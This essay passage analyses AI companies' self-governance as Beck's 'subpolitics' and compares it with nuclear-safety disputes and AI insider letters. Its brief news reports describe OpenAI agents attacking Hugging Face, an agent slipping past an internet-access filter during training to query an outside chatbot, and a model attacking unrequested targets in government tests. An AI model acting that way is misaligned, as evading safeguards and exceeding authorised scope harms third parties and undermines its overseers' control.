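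The public had no say in the change. GovAI points out that company frameworks like this one served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so lawmakers had begun to build on rules that the companies could rewrite. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and justify important changes, but they don't need the state's approval. If the promise to pause had been a law, repealing it would have required a debate and a vote in the legislature.

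### OpenAI stops, restarts and holds back a model

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "critical", the highest level on its own scale of danger, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. This pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

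*Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, reports that the company classified Astra as its first model at the critical level for cyberattacks on 1 September and began to release it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers was to have access to the model's full abilities. OpenAI had written the scale, judged where Astra stood on it, and decided which restrictions made a critical model fit for release.

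The second pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in a training run on 20 September got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. People outside the company could not check which explanation was right, or whether both were.

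OpenAI said it would resume the work when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The company both set this condition and will judge when it is met. As of 7 October 2026, it does not seem to have announced restarting the work.

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to the Reuters report on the story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model sometimes acted outside its authorised scope in OpenAI's internal tests. The public learned of the decision from a newspaper.

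From what is known, the pauses and the shelving look sensible, and they must have delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money. They are still subpolitics, because the concept is about who makes a decision, not whether it is a good one. A hospital that might have used GPT-6.1 Astra had no more say in withholding it than a worried citizen had in releasing its predecessor. Unreleased models can also affect people. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that another unreleased model had written.

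### Risk without consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares such companies to a taxi driver. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no, but the driver at least gave you the choice. Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström wrote, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake.

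Häggström mentions two other differences between the cases. A new AI model may do far more good than saving five minutes, and nobody knows the probability of disaster. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but this is little evidence about the odds, since the driver would also make it across 99 times out of 100.

Even a small risk adds up if companies keep taking it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole, given what the technology might prevent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98³⁵).

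Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He saw no sign of such elections in 2025. He does not demand consent from every individual. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one, but if each of eight billion people could refuse an AI model, a single refusal would stop it for everyone. The same rule would have stopped most technology in history.

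Häggström grants that people expose one another to small risks all the time without asking. He even accepts that crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914. His complaint therefore depends on the danger being large, or at least on the companies having failed to show that it is small, and anyone confident that the risk is one in a trillion can reject his complaint.

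His remedy also has a problem, since Americans cannot consent on behalf of people in Kenya or Japan. Moving the decision to a government doesn't guarantee consent either, as his historical example shows. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The government went ahead with the test anyway. It ran the project in secret, so nobody asked the public.

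### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to do the same, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

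Amodei's essay is consistent with what Anthropic said in February. If stopping alone is useless, the obvious step is to ask everyone to slow down. But Anthropic had given up one of the few commitments that its rivals could have been pressed to copy, which cannot have made coordination easier.

The essay also blurs the line between passive and active subpolitics. Holzer and Sørensen distinguish the two by intention. In the passive kind, scientists and managers change society without political aims, while in the active kind, campaigners pursue political aims from outside the state. Amodei does both, because he runs a company whose products change society and campaigns over how fast they should change it.

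Beck would have had misgivings about a slowdown arranged by the companies. He described a common complaint among political scientists of his day that organised interests prepare decisions in private and leave politicians to defend them as their own. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. An agreement to slow down would probably need more help from the state than this accord provides, because competitors who jointly hold back a product may breach competition law.

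### What kind of power is it?

Holzer and Sørensen start from the common definition of politics as making decisions that bind a whole group, and ask in what sense a laboratory or a shopper makes such decisions. OpenAI, for example, cannot tax or imprison anyone. Holzer and Sørensen direct the question at Anthony Giddens, a British sociologist who treated individual lifestyle choices as political, and Michael Greven, a German political scientist who came close to equating politics with decision-making. They object that if every decision is political, there is little point in having a separate word for subpolitics.

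Beck defined politics by its results, as the shaping and changing of the conditions in which people live. A clerk who loses her job to an AI model is affected whether or not anyone passed a law, but his definition would also count a successful novelist as a politician. Holzer and Sørensen improve on it by asking how subpolitical actors get their way.

Part of their explanation is the power to punish. Bribing a minister is a crime, but a company can legally threaten to move its factory abroad, and the threat may work just as well. Anthropic's warning about less careful rivals was not a threat, but it could have a similar effect on a regulator, who has to consider that strict rules might move the most advanced work elsewhere.

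In related work, they add what sociologists call uncertainty absorption. Someone studies confusing evidence and passes on only the conclusion, which everyone else relies on because they can't examine the evidence themselves. When OpenAI announced that Astra was critical but fit for restricted release, ministers and customers received a conclusion of this kind. With these additions, subpolitics covers decisions that other people cannot easily refuse or check, and no longer has to cover everything that changes anybody's life.

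Holzer and Sørensen are less sure than Beck that such decisions should come under democratic control. They remark that if companies had to make investment decisions democratically, society would have to live with the side effects of that too.

### Does Beck leave room for opponents?

In *On the Political*, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2005) argues that democracy needs adversaries, people who accept the same democratic rules but want different societies and try to defeat one another. She names Beck and Giddens as the sociologists behind a "post-political" outlook that no longer recognizes this. In her account, Beck expects the spread of doubt to calm political conflict, because people who no longer think they possess the truth will compromise. Experts, politicians, industrialists and citizens can reach a consensus in new public forums. Beck dismissed left and right as "crutches of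 the past". Mouffe objects to any theory that reduces politics to technical moves and neutral procedures, because she thinks no ground is neutral and existing power relations always shape the outcome.

She seems largely right about AI. Almost everyone in the dispute over existential AI risk admits to great uncertainty, but this has not made them noticeably gentler. Doubt can even sharpen a conflict, since neither side can win with evidence and each wants the other to carry the burden of proof. People also have opposed interests that doubt doesn't remove. A company that sells AI to replace translators and a translator with a mortgage may agree that the future is uncertain and still want incompatible things.

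Beck can reply to Mouffe that his 1986 book describes many conflicts between opponents. He wrote that risks always have winners as well as losers, and that disputes over them "drive wedges into the business camp" because one firm can benefit from another's scandal. Differential politics would protect critics so that they could keep disagreeing. Mouffe mainly criticizes his later writing about reinventing politics, where he was more hopeful about consensus.

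The reply defends the book better than it answers Mouffe. When nuclear physicists oppose each other, they are mostly arguing about who has made a mistake. An engineer could prove that an AI model is perfectly safe without addressing whether anyone should be allowed to build a safe model that does most people's jobs. Mouffe would call that the political question, and the dispute over it needs to include people who aren't engineers.

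### What states still decide

Beck thought the state still had some power. He wrote that it keeps its monopoly over foreign and military policy and over the use of force at home. For AI, this is a large exception to subpolitics. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. In 2025 its defence department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. China's rules for humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

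Governments also decide when to leave companies alone. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Elected politicians made these choices after hearing a lot about the dangers. This fits poorly with Beck's description of politicians as promoting a development they had no inkling of. If lawmakers know about a danger and deliberately leave companies free to decide, the companies have at least a weak mandate.

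Beck's best reply is that general permission to act is not approval of each act. The Europeans who moved the deadlines did not vote on the release of Astra. The British government's AI Security Institute did test the model before release, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), in 29.2% of runs the model attacked simulated targets it had not been asked to attack, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The institute reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, and it has no legal power to stop a release.

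Beck was wrong insofar as he portrayed governments as passive, but right that they tend to act late and depend on companies for access and information. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", which may eventually change this. Three days later, OpenAI could apparently still decide whether the public would ever get GPT-6.1 Astra.

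## How the anti-nuclear movement challenged official experts

In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and decided whether each reactor was safe enough to run. It also employed, directly or through its laboratories, many of the people who knew enough to contradict it. Governments in West Germany and Britain relied on similarly small circles of experts. Critics challenged these experts in all three countries, but in very different forums and with very different results.

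### The emergency-cooling hearings

In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, who had a bachelor's degree in economics from Harvard, found an AEC notice that gave the public thirty days to request a hearing on a new reactor at Plymouth, Massachusetts. He took it to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group formed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a chapter from the 1970s that Princeton University has put online, describes what followed. It is plainly written from Ford's side, but it quotes the hearing transcripts at length.

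Ford and the group's physicists focused on the emergency core-cooling system. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in its fuel is still decaying. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the emergency system has about a minute to flood the core again. In late 1970, engineers at the AEC's testing station in Idaho tested this on a small model, and escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the same break. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail. But the computer programs had predicted success, and the AEC relied on such programs to judge real reactors.

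In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety criteria, which every reactor running or awaiting a licence could meet. Ford, the MIT physicist Henry Kendall and their colleague James MacKenzie went through the calculations and found that they assumed the fuel rods would keep their shape. At the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, rods had buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted peak. The AEC cancelled funding for those experiments the same month it issued the criteria.

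After a local licensing board questioned the criteria, the AEC called national hearings, which opened in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974) point out in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* that the AEC staffed the hearing board with its own employees. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, eighteen electricity companies and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, for which the UCS did the technical work. The coalition could cross-examine witnesses but could not subpoena people or documents. Its lawyer, Myron Cherry, threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the AEC then released most of the internal memoranda he wanted. He received other papers by post in unmarked envelopes.

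The memoranda and the cross-examination showed that many of the AEC's own specialists shared the critics' doubts. Robert Colmar, who had objected to the criteria before the AEC issued them, told the hearing that they were "a triumph of hope over reason". An Oak Ridge metallurgist read out the names of twenty-eight colleagues who had similar reservations. Stephen Hanauer, who chaired the task force behind the criteria, defended them against a member of his team who doubted them. When Cherry asked which of the two understood the matter better, Hanauer said his colleague did.

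Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development and its safety research, insisted that no important data were missing. When Ford asked which documents he had consulted for his written testimony, Shaw could not recall any. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho for a contractor, testified that Shaw's office inhibited free discussion of his laboratory's views on safety. He thought the office wanted to avoid spending time on questions from the public. Haire later lost his position and was given another, but officially this was not a reprisal.

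A lawyer for the manufacturer Westinghouse sarcastically asked Ford and Kendall whether anybody knew more about emergency cooling than they did. They readily deferred to the AEC's engineers. Kendall said these engineers knew enough, but nobody heard them. His idea of counter-expertise is more modest than Beck's, which has nuclear physics opposing nuclear physics. Much of the critical knowledge already existed inside the AEC. Ford and Kendall gave it a public forum, and because they didn't work for the AEC, it could not transfer them to another department.

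In the autumn of 1972, while the hearings were still under way, the AEC told its local boards to disregard the emergency-cooling issue and proceed with licensing seventeen plants. On 28 December 1973 it disappointed its critics by adopting only slightly stricter criteria, based on changes that Kendall had called largely "cosmetic".

In May 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took the safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw, and within weeks she demanded his resignation. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work, but not its job of promoting nuclear power. The hearings were one cause of these changes. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, also describes a court defeat over environmental reviews and rivalries between congressional committees.

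### One meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years

Wellock, the NRC's historian, shows that the AEC had meanwhile started work on a different answer to its critics, a study of accident probabilities. A 1957 study had estimated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, but nobody could say with any confidence how likely that was. An update in the mid-1960s raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths, and the AEC withheld it until Cherry threatened to sue. AEC leaders hoped the probability study would overshadow these figures. One commissioner, James Ramey, said of the project, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

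The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. No American commercial reactor of the type his team of about sixty people was studying had suffered a meltdown, so they had to calculate the odds of one from the reliability of the parts. Their report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is usually called WASH-1400. It combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one such system and traces it back to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it.

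Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two pumps can cool the core. Each pump fails one time in a hundred. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so this path leads to a meltdown once in 10 million reactor-years. Now suppose that one time in a thousand a single fault, such as a fire in shared cables, disables both pumps, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The pumps then fail together about eleven times in 10,000, and a meltdown by this path becomes eleven times as likely.

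Rasmussen's team examined thousands of real paths, added up the probabilities of the important ones, and estimated about one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, the chance of a meltdown would be one in 200 each year. Over thirty years, 100 identical reactors accumulate 3,000 reactor-years, which gives 0.15 expected meltdowns and a 14% chance of at least one. The team estimated that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction, and the table applies the same factor to the meltdown figure.

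| Meltdowns per reactor-year | Expected in 3,000 reactor-years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.75 | 53% |

The figure surprised even Rasmussen. According to Wellock, people in the industry had long assumed the chance of a meltdown was about one in a million. The AEC had wanted the study partly for public relations, but it made meltdowns look about fifty times more likely than the agency's experts had believed.

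WASH-1400 estimated that the most likely kind of meltdown would kill nobody and cause less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. It put the chance of an accident at any of 100 reactors killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so. But this comparison counted only people who died soon after the accident. The study also described an accident, with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, that would cause about 170 additional cancers a year, or roughly 5,000 over thirty years. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is one in 10,000 per year, a hundred times higher than the chance of a meteorite killing 1,000 people.

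The team explicitly left it to "a broader segment of society" to decide what level of risk was acceptable, and Beck would have had little reason to object to that. But a chart that places reactors beside meteorites suggests to readers that no reasonable person would worry about reactors.

### Why the error bounds were too narrow

Gruss (1974) reported in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* that the UCS and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, had told the AEC that the draft seriously underestimated the hazards. The UCS then published its own review of the final version, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings, the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included past critics and defenders of the study.

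In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found the study's method sound but its error bounds "greatly understated". Many components had too few failure records to support the numbers. The study's team had not dealt adequately with common-cause failures, had used some wrong statistical methods, and had carried uncertainties inconsistently from one step to the next. Nobody can prove that a list of possible accidents is complete, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team claimed.

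There was too little operating experience to confirm the calculated meltdown rate. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, but there would be a 5% chance of such a clean record even if the true rate were one per 100 reactor-years. Experience could therefore rule out rates well above that level, but the claim that the rate was 200 times lower rested on calculation. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist and a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever justify much confidence in figures far below the limit set by experience.

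Some of the errors made the risk look too low, and others made it look too high. In March 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire disabled much of the emergency equipment, so a single cause had defeated several safeguards. But the operators improvised and kept the core cool, and WASH-1400's estimate made almost no allowance for such improvisation. The reviewers therefore could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low. Lewis repeated this on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, saying that the team had understated the uncertainty but not necessarily the risk.

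Some analysts thought the estimate was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that it was most likely twelve times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of thirteen. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, accepted that the bounds might be too narrow but disputed the word "greatly".

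Lewis's group also complained that a "peer comment" on reactor safety could now be "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Attacks from both serious and unserious critics had made the NRC's staff defensive, and it kept justifying calculations that it should have abandoned.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and told Congress it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, in a statement sent by its chairman (Hendrie, 1979). Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. If the rate had been one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one in the first 300 reactor-years would have been 1.5%. The accident was therefore evidence that the true rate was higher, though a single event can't show by how much.

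The Three Mile Island accident restored the standing of probabilistic risk assessment. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock describes how regulators returned to fault trees afterwards, mainly to find weak points in reactors. The critics had improved official science without refuting the method, by forcing its users to admit how little they could conclude from the final risk estimate.

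### Winegrowers and counter-experts in West Germany

West German opposition to nuclear power grew out of a local dispute. The state of Baden-Württemberg wanted a nuclear power station at Wyhl, a village on the Rhine near the vineyards of the Kaiserstuhl hills. Winegrowers feared that vapour from the cooling towers would bring fog and reduce the sunshine reaching their grapes, but in January 1975 about 55% of voters in a local ballot supported selling the land for the plant.

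Opponents occupied the construction site at Wyhl on 18 February 1975, a day after work began. Police removed them two days later, but on 23 February some 28,000 people gathered there and protesters took the site back. They stayed for months and ran an adult education centre in the woods, where farmers listened to physicists.

In 1977 the administrative court in Freiburg stopped the project because the design had no shield to contain a bursting reactor vessel. WASH-1400 had dismissed vessel failure as too unlikely to affect the overall risk of American reactors. The judges thought the possible damage was so great that the operator had to guard against it even if it was unlikely. A higher court reversed the ruling in 1982, but by then the state government was losing interest, and nobody ever built the plant.

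The Wyhl dispute convinced opponents that they needed scientists of their own. In November 1977 a group of them founded the Öko-Institut (Institute for Applied Ecology) in Freiburg to do research for citizens' groups, initially with money from its members. In 1980 it published *Energiewende* ("energy transition"), a plan for prosperity without oil or uranium. The plan questioned whether West Germany needed reactors at all, an objection that supporters of nuclear power could not answer by designing a better reactor.

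In 1979 the state government of Lower Saxony gave such critics a hearing. Ernst Albrecht, its conservative premier, had to decide whether to approve a huge centre for reprocessing and storing nuclear waste at Gorleben. From 28 March to 3 April, critical scientists, many of them from abroad, debated the plans in Hanover with experts who supported them, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker chaired. The accident at Three Mile Island began on the opening day, and on 31 March around 100,000 people marched through Hanover.

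In May Albrecht announced that the reprocessing plant could be made safe in principle but was not politically feasible. He rejected the critics' technical case but dropped the plant, so one can read his decision as either a defeat or a victory for them. The experts' debate clearly did not decide the matter by itself. Germany continued to explore the Gorleben salt dome as a permanent waste store, with interruptions, and excluded the site only in 2020.

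### The Windscale inquiry

In 1977 British Nuclear Fuels wanted to build a plant at Windscale in Cumbria that would recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. Roger Parker, a High Court judge, heard evidence for a hundred days between June and November. Objectors could call their own experts and cross-examine the company's. Parker nevertheless sided firmly with the company in his report, which the government published in March 1978, and Parliament approved the plant.

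Brian Wynne, who later studied the Cumbrian sheep farmers, took part in the inquiry as an objector. In *Rationality and Ritual* (1982) he argued that it had turned a political disagreement into a search for facts. Many objectors doubted whether Britain should commit itself to plutonium for generations, and whether it could trust the institutions that would look after the plutonium. Parker treated the plant largely as a single proposal whose effects experts could establish. Witnesses who distrusted the nuclear industry then had to prove a specific error, or their distrust would look like mere emotion.

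The comparison with the American hearings supports Wynne, though he was not a neutral observer, since his side had lost the case. Cross-examination worked for Ford because he was disputing the technical claim that emergency cooling would work. It is much less useful for arguing that a country should choose a different future. Still, Parker did look beyond technical details by asking whether Britain should reprocess such fuel at all, and any judge has to draw a boundary somewhere.

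### From critics to official advisers

German critics eventually moved into official posts. The Greens entered the federal government in 1998, and the following year their environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, replaced the membership of the national Reactor Safety Commission. Lothar Hahn of the Öko-Institut became its chairman, and his colleague Michael Sailer succeeded him in 2002. The institute came to depend mainly on commissioned research, much of it for public authorities.

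This looks like the end of a monopoly, because people whom officials had once kept out were now advising ministers. The Öko-Institut also became a different kind of critic. An organisation that works for a ministry can still contradict it, but its employees have more to lose than Ford had in 1972. The institute did not gain a monopoly of its own, because power companies and universities still employed many engineers who disagreed with it.

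Beck also became an adviser when Chancellor Angela Merkel appointed him to a seventeen-member ethics commission on energy after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The other members included churchmen, politicians, a trade union leader and the head of the chemical company BASF, but no nuclear engineer. The Reactor Safety Commission assessed the German plants separately and found them fairly robust, but the ethics commission still recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years.

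Its members disagreed about how to think about the danger. Some held that a nuclear disaster has no clear limits in space or time, so nobody can weigh it against anything else, a position close to Beck's own. Others thought people should compare the risks of all energy sources, as they do with other choices. Both groups concluded that Germany should give up nuclear power, the second because it considered the alternatives less dangerous.

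The commission asked the wider question that, according to Wynne, Parker had avoided. But it had only eight weeks, and before it met Merkel had already ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months, so it is hard to know whether it could have changed her policy. Parliament voted for the phase-out on 30 June by a very large majority, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023.

### Did leaving nuclear power cost lives?

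Air pollution from coal plants kills people even when the plants run normally. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, modelled how German power stations would have run if the reactors closed after Fukushima had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and put the total cost at $12 billion a year. In the 2022 version, they lowered the annual cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from early deaths.

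The phase-out's estimated death toll is hard to reconcile with the commission's conclusion. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a UN-led group, estimated that the accident would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Greenpeace put the toll at about 93,000. If the phase-out caused 1,100 deaths a year, the closed reactors would have had to cause an accident as deadly as Chernobyl every four years to kill as many people, or every 85 years on Greenpeace's figure. This comparison leaves out abandoned towns and farmland, which matter a great deal, but the difference in deaths is large.

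Defenders of the phase-out answer that the comparison depends on what would have happened otherwise. The movement that opposed reactors also campaigned for wind and solar power, and the government that first agreed to the phase-out also passed the law subsidising renewables. Without that movement, Germany might have kept its reactors and built fewer wind turbines. Between 2010 and 2023, German coal generation roughly halved even as nuclear generation disappeared. This is a fair defence of the movement's overall legacy, but not of the 2011 decision, because Germany could have burned less coal by keeping its reactors running alongside the turbines already planned.

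Kharecha and Hansen (2013) calculated a larger figure, about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution that nuclear power had prevented worldwide between 1971 and 2009. Sovacool and colleagues raised the same objection, that Kharecha and Hansen had compared nuclear power only with fossil fuels and ignored renewables and energy efficiency. That objection is stronger for recent years than for the 1970s, when solar panels cost far too much to replace a power station.

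Ford and Kendall's request for better evidence about emergency cooling did little harm, and a regulator can heed such criticism without closing any reactors. The estimates of lost lives are an argument against the decision to close working reactors before coal plants, but not against letting critics question the experts.

### Six questions for comparison

The nuclear disputes suggest six questions to ask of any movement that challenges experts, including the AI safety movement.

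1. **Who pays the critics?** The government of Lower Saxony commissioned the critical scientists at Gorleben, while the objectors at Windscale received no public money. Public funding lets poorer critics take part, but the government may also choose whom to fund.

2. **Do they stand outside the industry?** Ford and Kendall did. Their most damaging witnesses did not, and some of them paid for it with their positions. Outsiders can speak more freely, whereas insiders usually know more.

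3. **Can they see documents and cross-examine?** Without the AEC's memoranda, Cherry would hardly have known what to ask. Without cross-examination, witnesses could have kept to their prepared statements.

4. **Does lay knowledge enter?** Ford was not a scientist, but he argued in the scientists' terms. The winegrowers at Wyhl brought something else, namely experience of the place and a reason to care about its weather.

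5. **Who bears the burden of proof?** The AEC went on licensing reactors while the evidence was in doubt, so the delay harmed the critics' case and not the industry's. The Freiburg court did the opposite and stopped a plant until its builders added a safeguard.

6. **Does the debate widen from the odds of an accident to whether people want the technology?** It did in the Öko-Institut's energy plan and in the ethics commission, but barely at the emergency-cooling hearings.

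These questions concern how open a dispute is, not who is right. A movement can do well on some and badly on others. The UCS was independent of the industry and forced the release of documents, but the hearings were so technical that few citizens could have followed them, let alone contributed. Thousands of people took part at Wyhl, but they could not have explained to a court what happens when a reactor vessel bursts.

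## The case that AI safety is a challenge from outside

Ford and Kendall found many of their best witnesses inside the Atomic Energy Commission, and the AI safety movement likewise draws much of its authority from people who helped build AI. Opponents can criticize these insiders on other grounds, but can hardly say they don't understand the technology. Since 2023, small protest groups have also given similar warnings in street demonstrations. Together, the insiders and protesters provide the best case that the movement combines counter-expertise with subpolitics from below, as Beck hoped.

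### Scientists and staff who dissent

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on neural networks, the programs that learn from examples and underlie today's AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn publicly that people might lose control of AI. Bengio then led an international scientific report on AI safety, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI without goals of its own. LeCun still thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced.

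Beck wanted disputes like this one, because he thought outsiders could judge a laboratory's plans only when its experts contradicted one another. But Kendall could point to fuel rods that had burst in a test, whereas Hinton and Bengio were mostly extrapolating. Still, neither Hinton nor Bengio had an obvious reason to disparage his life's work, so their change of mind is some evidence that the danger deserves attention. It is much weaker evidence about how large the danger is, and LeCun's disagreement should also be weighed.

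Employees know things that even Hinton doesn't, such as what an unreleased model did in last week's tests. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter about their right to speak. As The Hill reported, they argued that without effective government oversight of the companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But broad confidentiality agreements let them raise their concerns only with the companies themselves. They asked the companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks.

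One of the thirteen, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign such an agreement when he left OpenAI, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the clause after journalists wrote about it. The dispute was about the relations of definition, since a danger is unlikely to be publicly recognized as a risk if employees aren't allowed to describe it.

Jacob Coxon reached a larger audience when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, so leaving probably cost him money.

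That month protesters also took an Anthropic researcher's estimate to the prime minister's door in Downing Street. According to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), the researcher had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), also reported from Downing Street that week, gave a 10% chance "by the end of the decade", which was only three or four years away. Either way, the figure was a judgement that protesters had no means of checking.

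### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest statement by insiders, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. It began by noting that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Reece (2026) quotes its central idea, that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks and strengthen oversight. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary.

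On the first day, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, two of its co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signers, so nearly a quarter withheld their names even though Amodei had given his. The total was 1,224 a day later and, according to the software developer Simon Willison, 1,324 in early August. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

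If the companies endorse a letter, it is fair to ask whom it challenges. The letter asks the government for help and sets no limit at which a company would have to slow down, so an executive could sign it while giving up little. Meanwhile, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was backing Leading the Future, a network of political committees that, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, supports candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and opposes those who don't. A company can therefore endorse a way to slow AI development in the future while one of its leaders helps fund campaigns against politicians who might introduce it.

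The 2024 letter was more of a challenge, since it asked the companies for something they had been unwilling to give. A 2025 letter from the Future of Life Institute was too, since it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. A company trying to build superintelligence could not agree to this ban without stopping. Requiring public buy-in would also give the public a say even if every scientist were satisfied, which is close to the collective consent that Häggström wanted.

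"Pacing the Frontier" still has some force. Its signatories will find it awkward to call a regulator alarmist for proposing the same thing, and a company that endorses a warning can't easily punish an employee for repeating it. Curtis Haire, who criticised the Atomic Energy Commission at the cooling hearings, had no such protection. The letter challenges the government's inaction and the race between companies, but not the companies' power to decide what they build.

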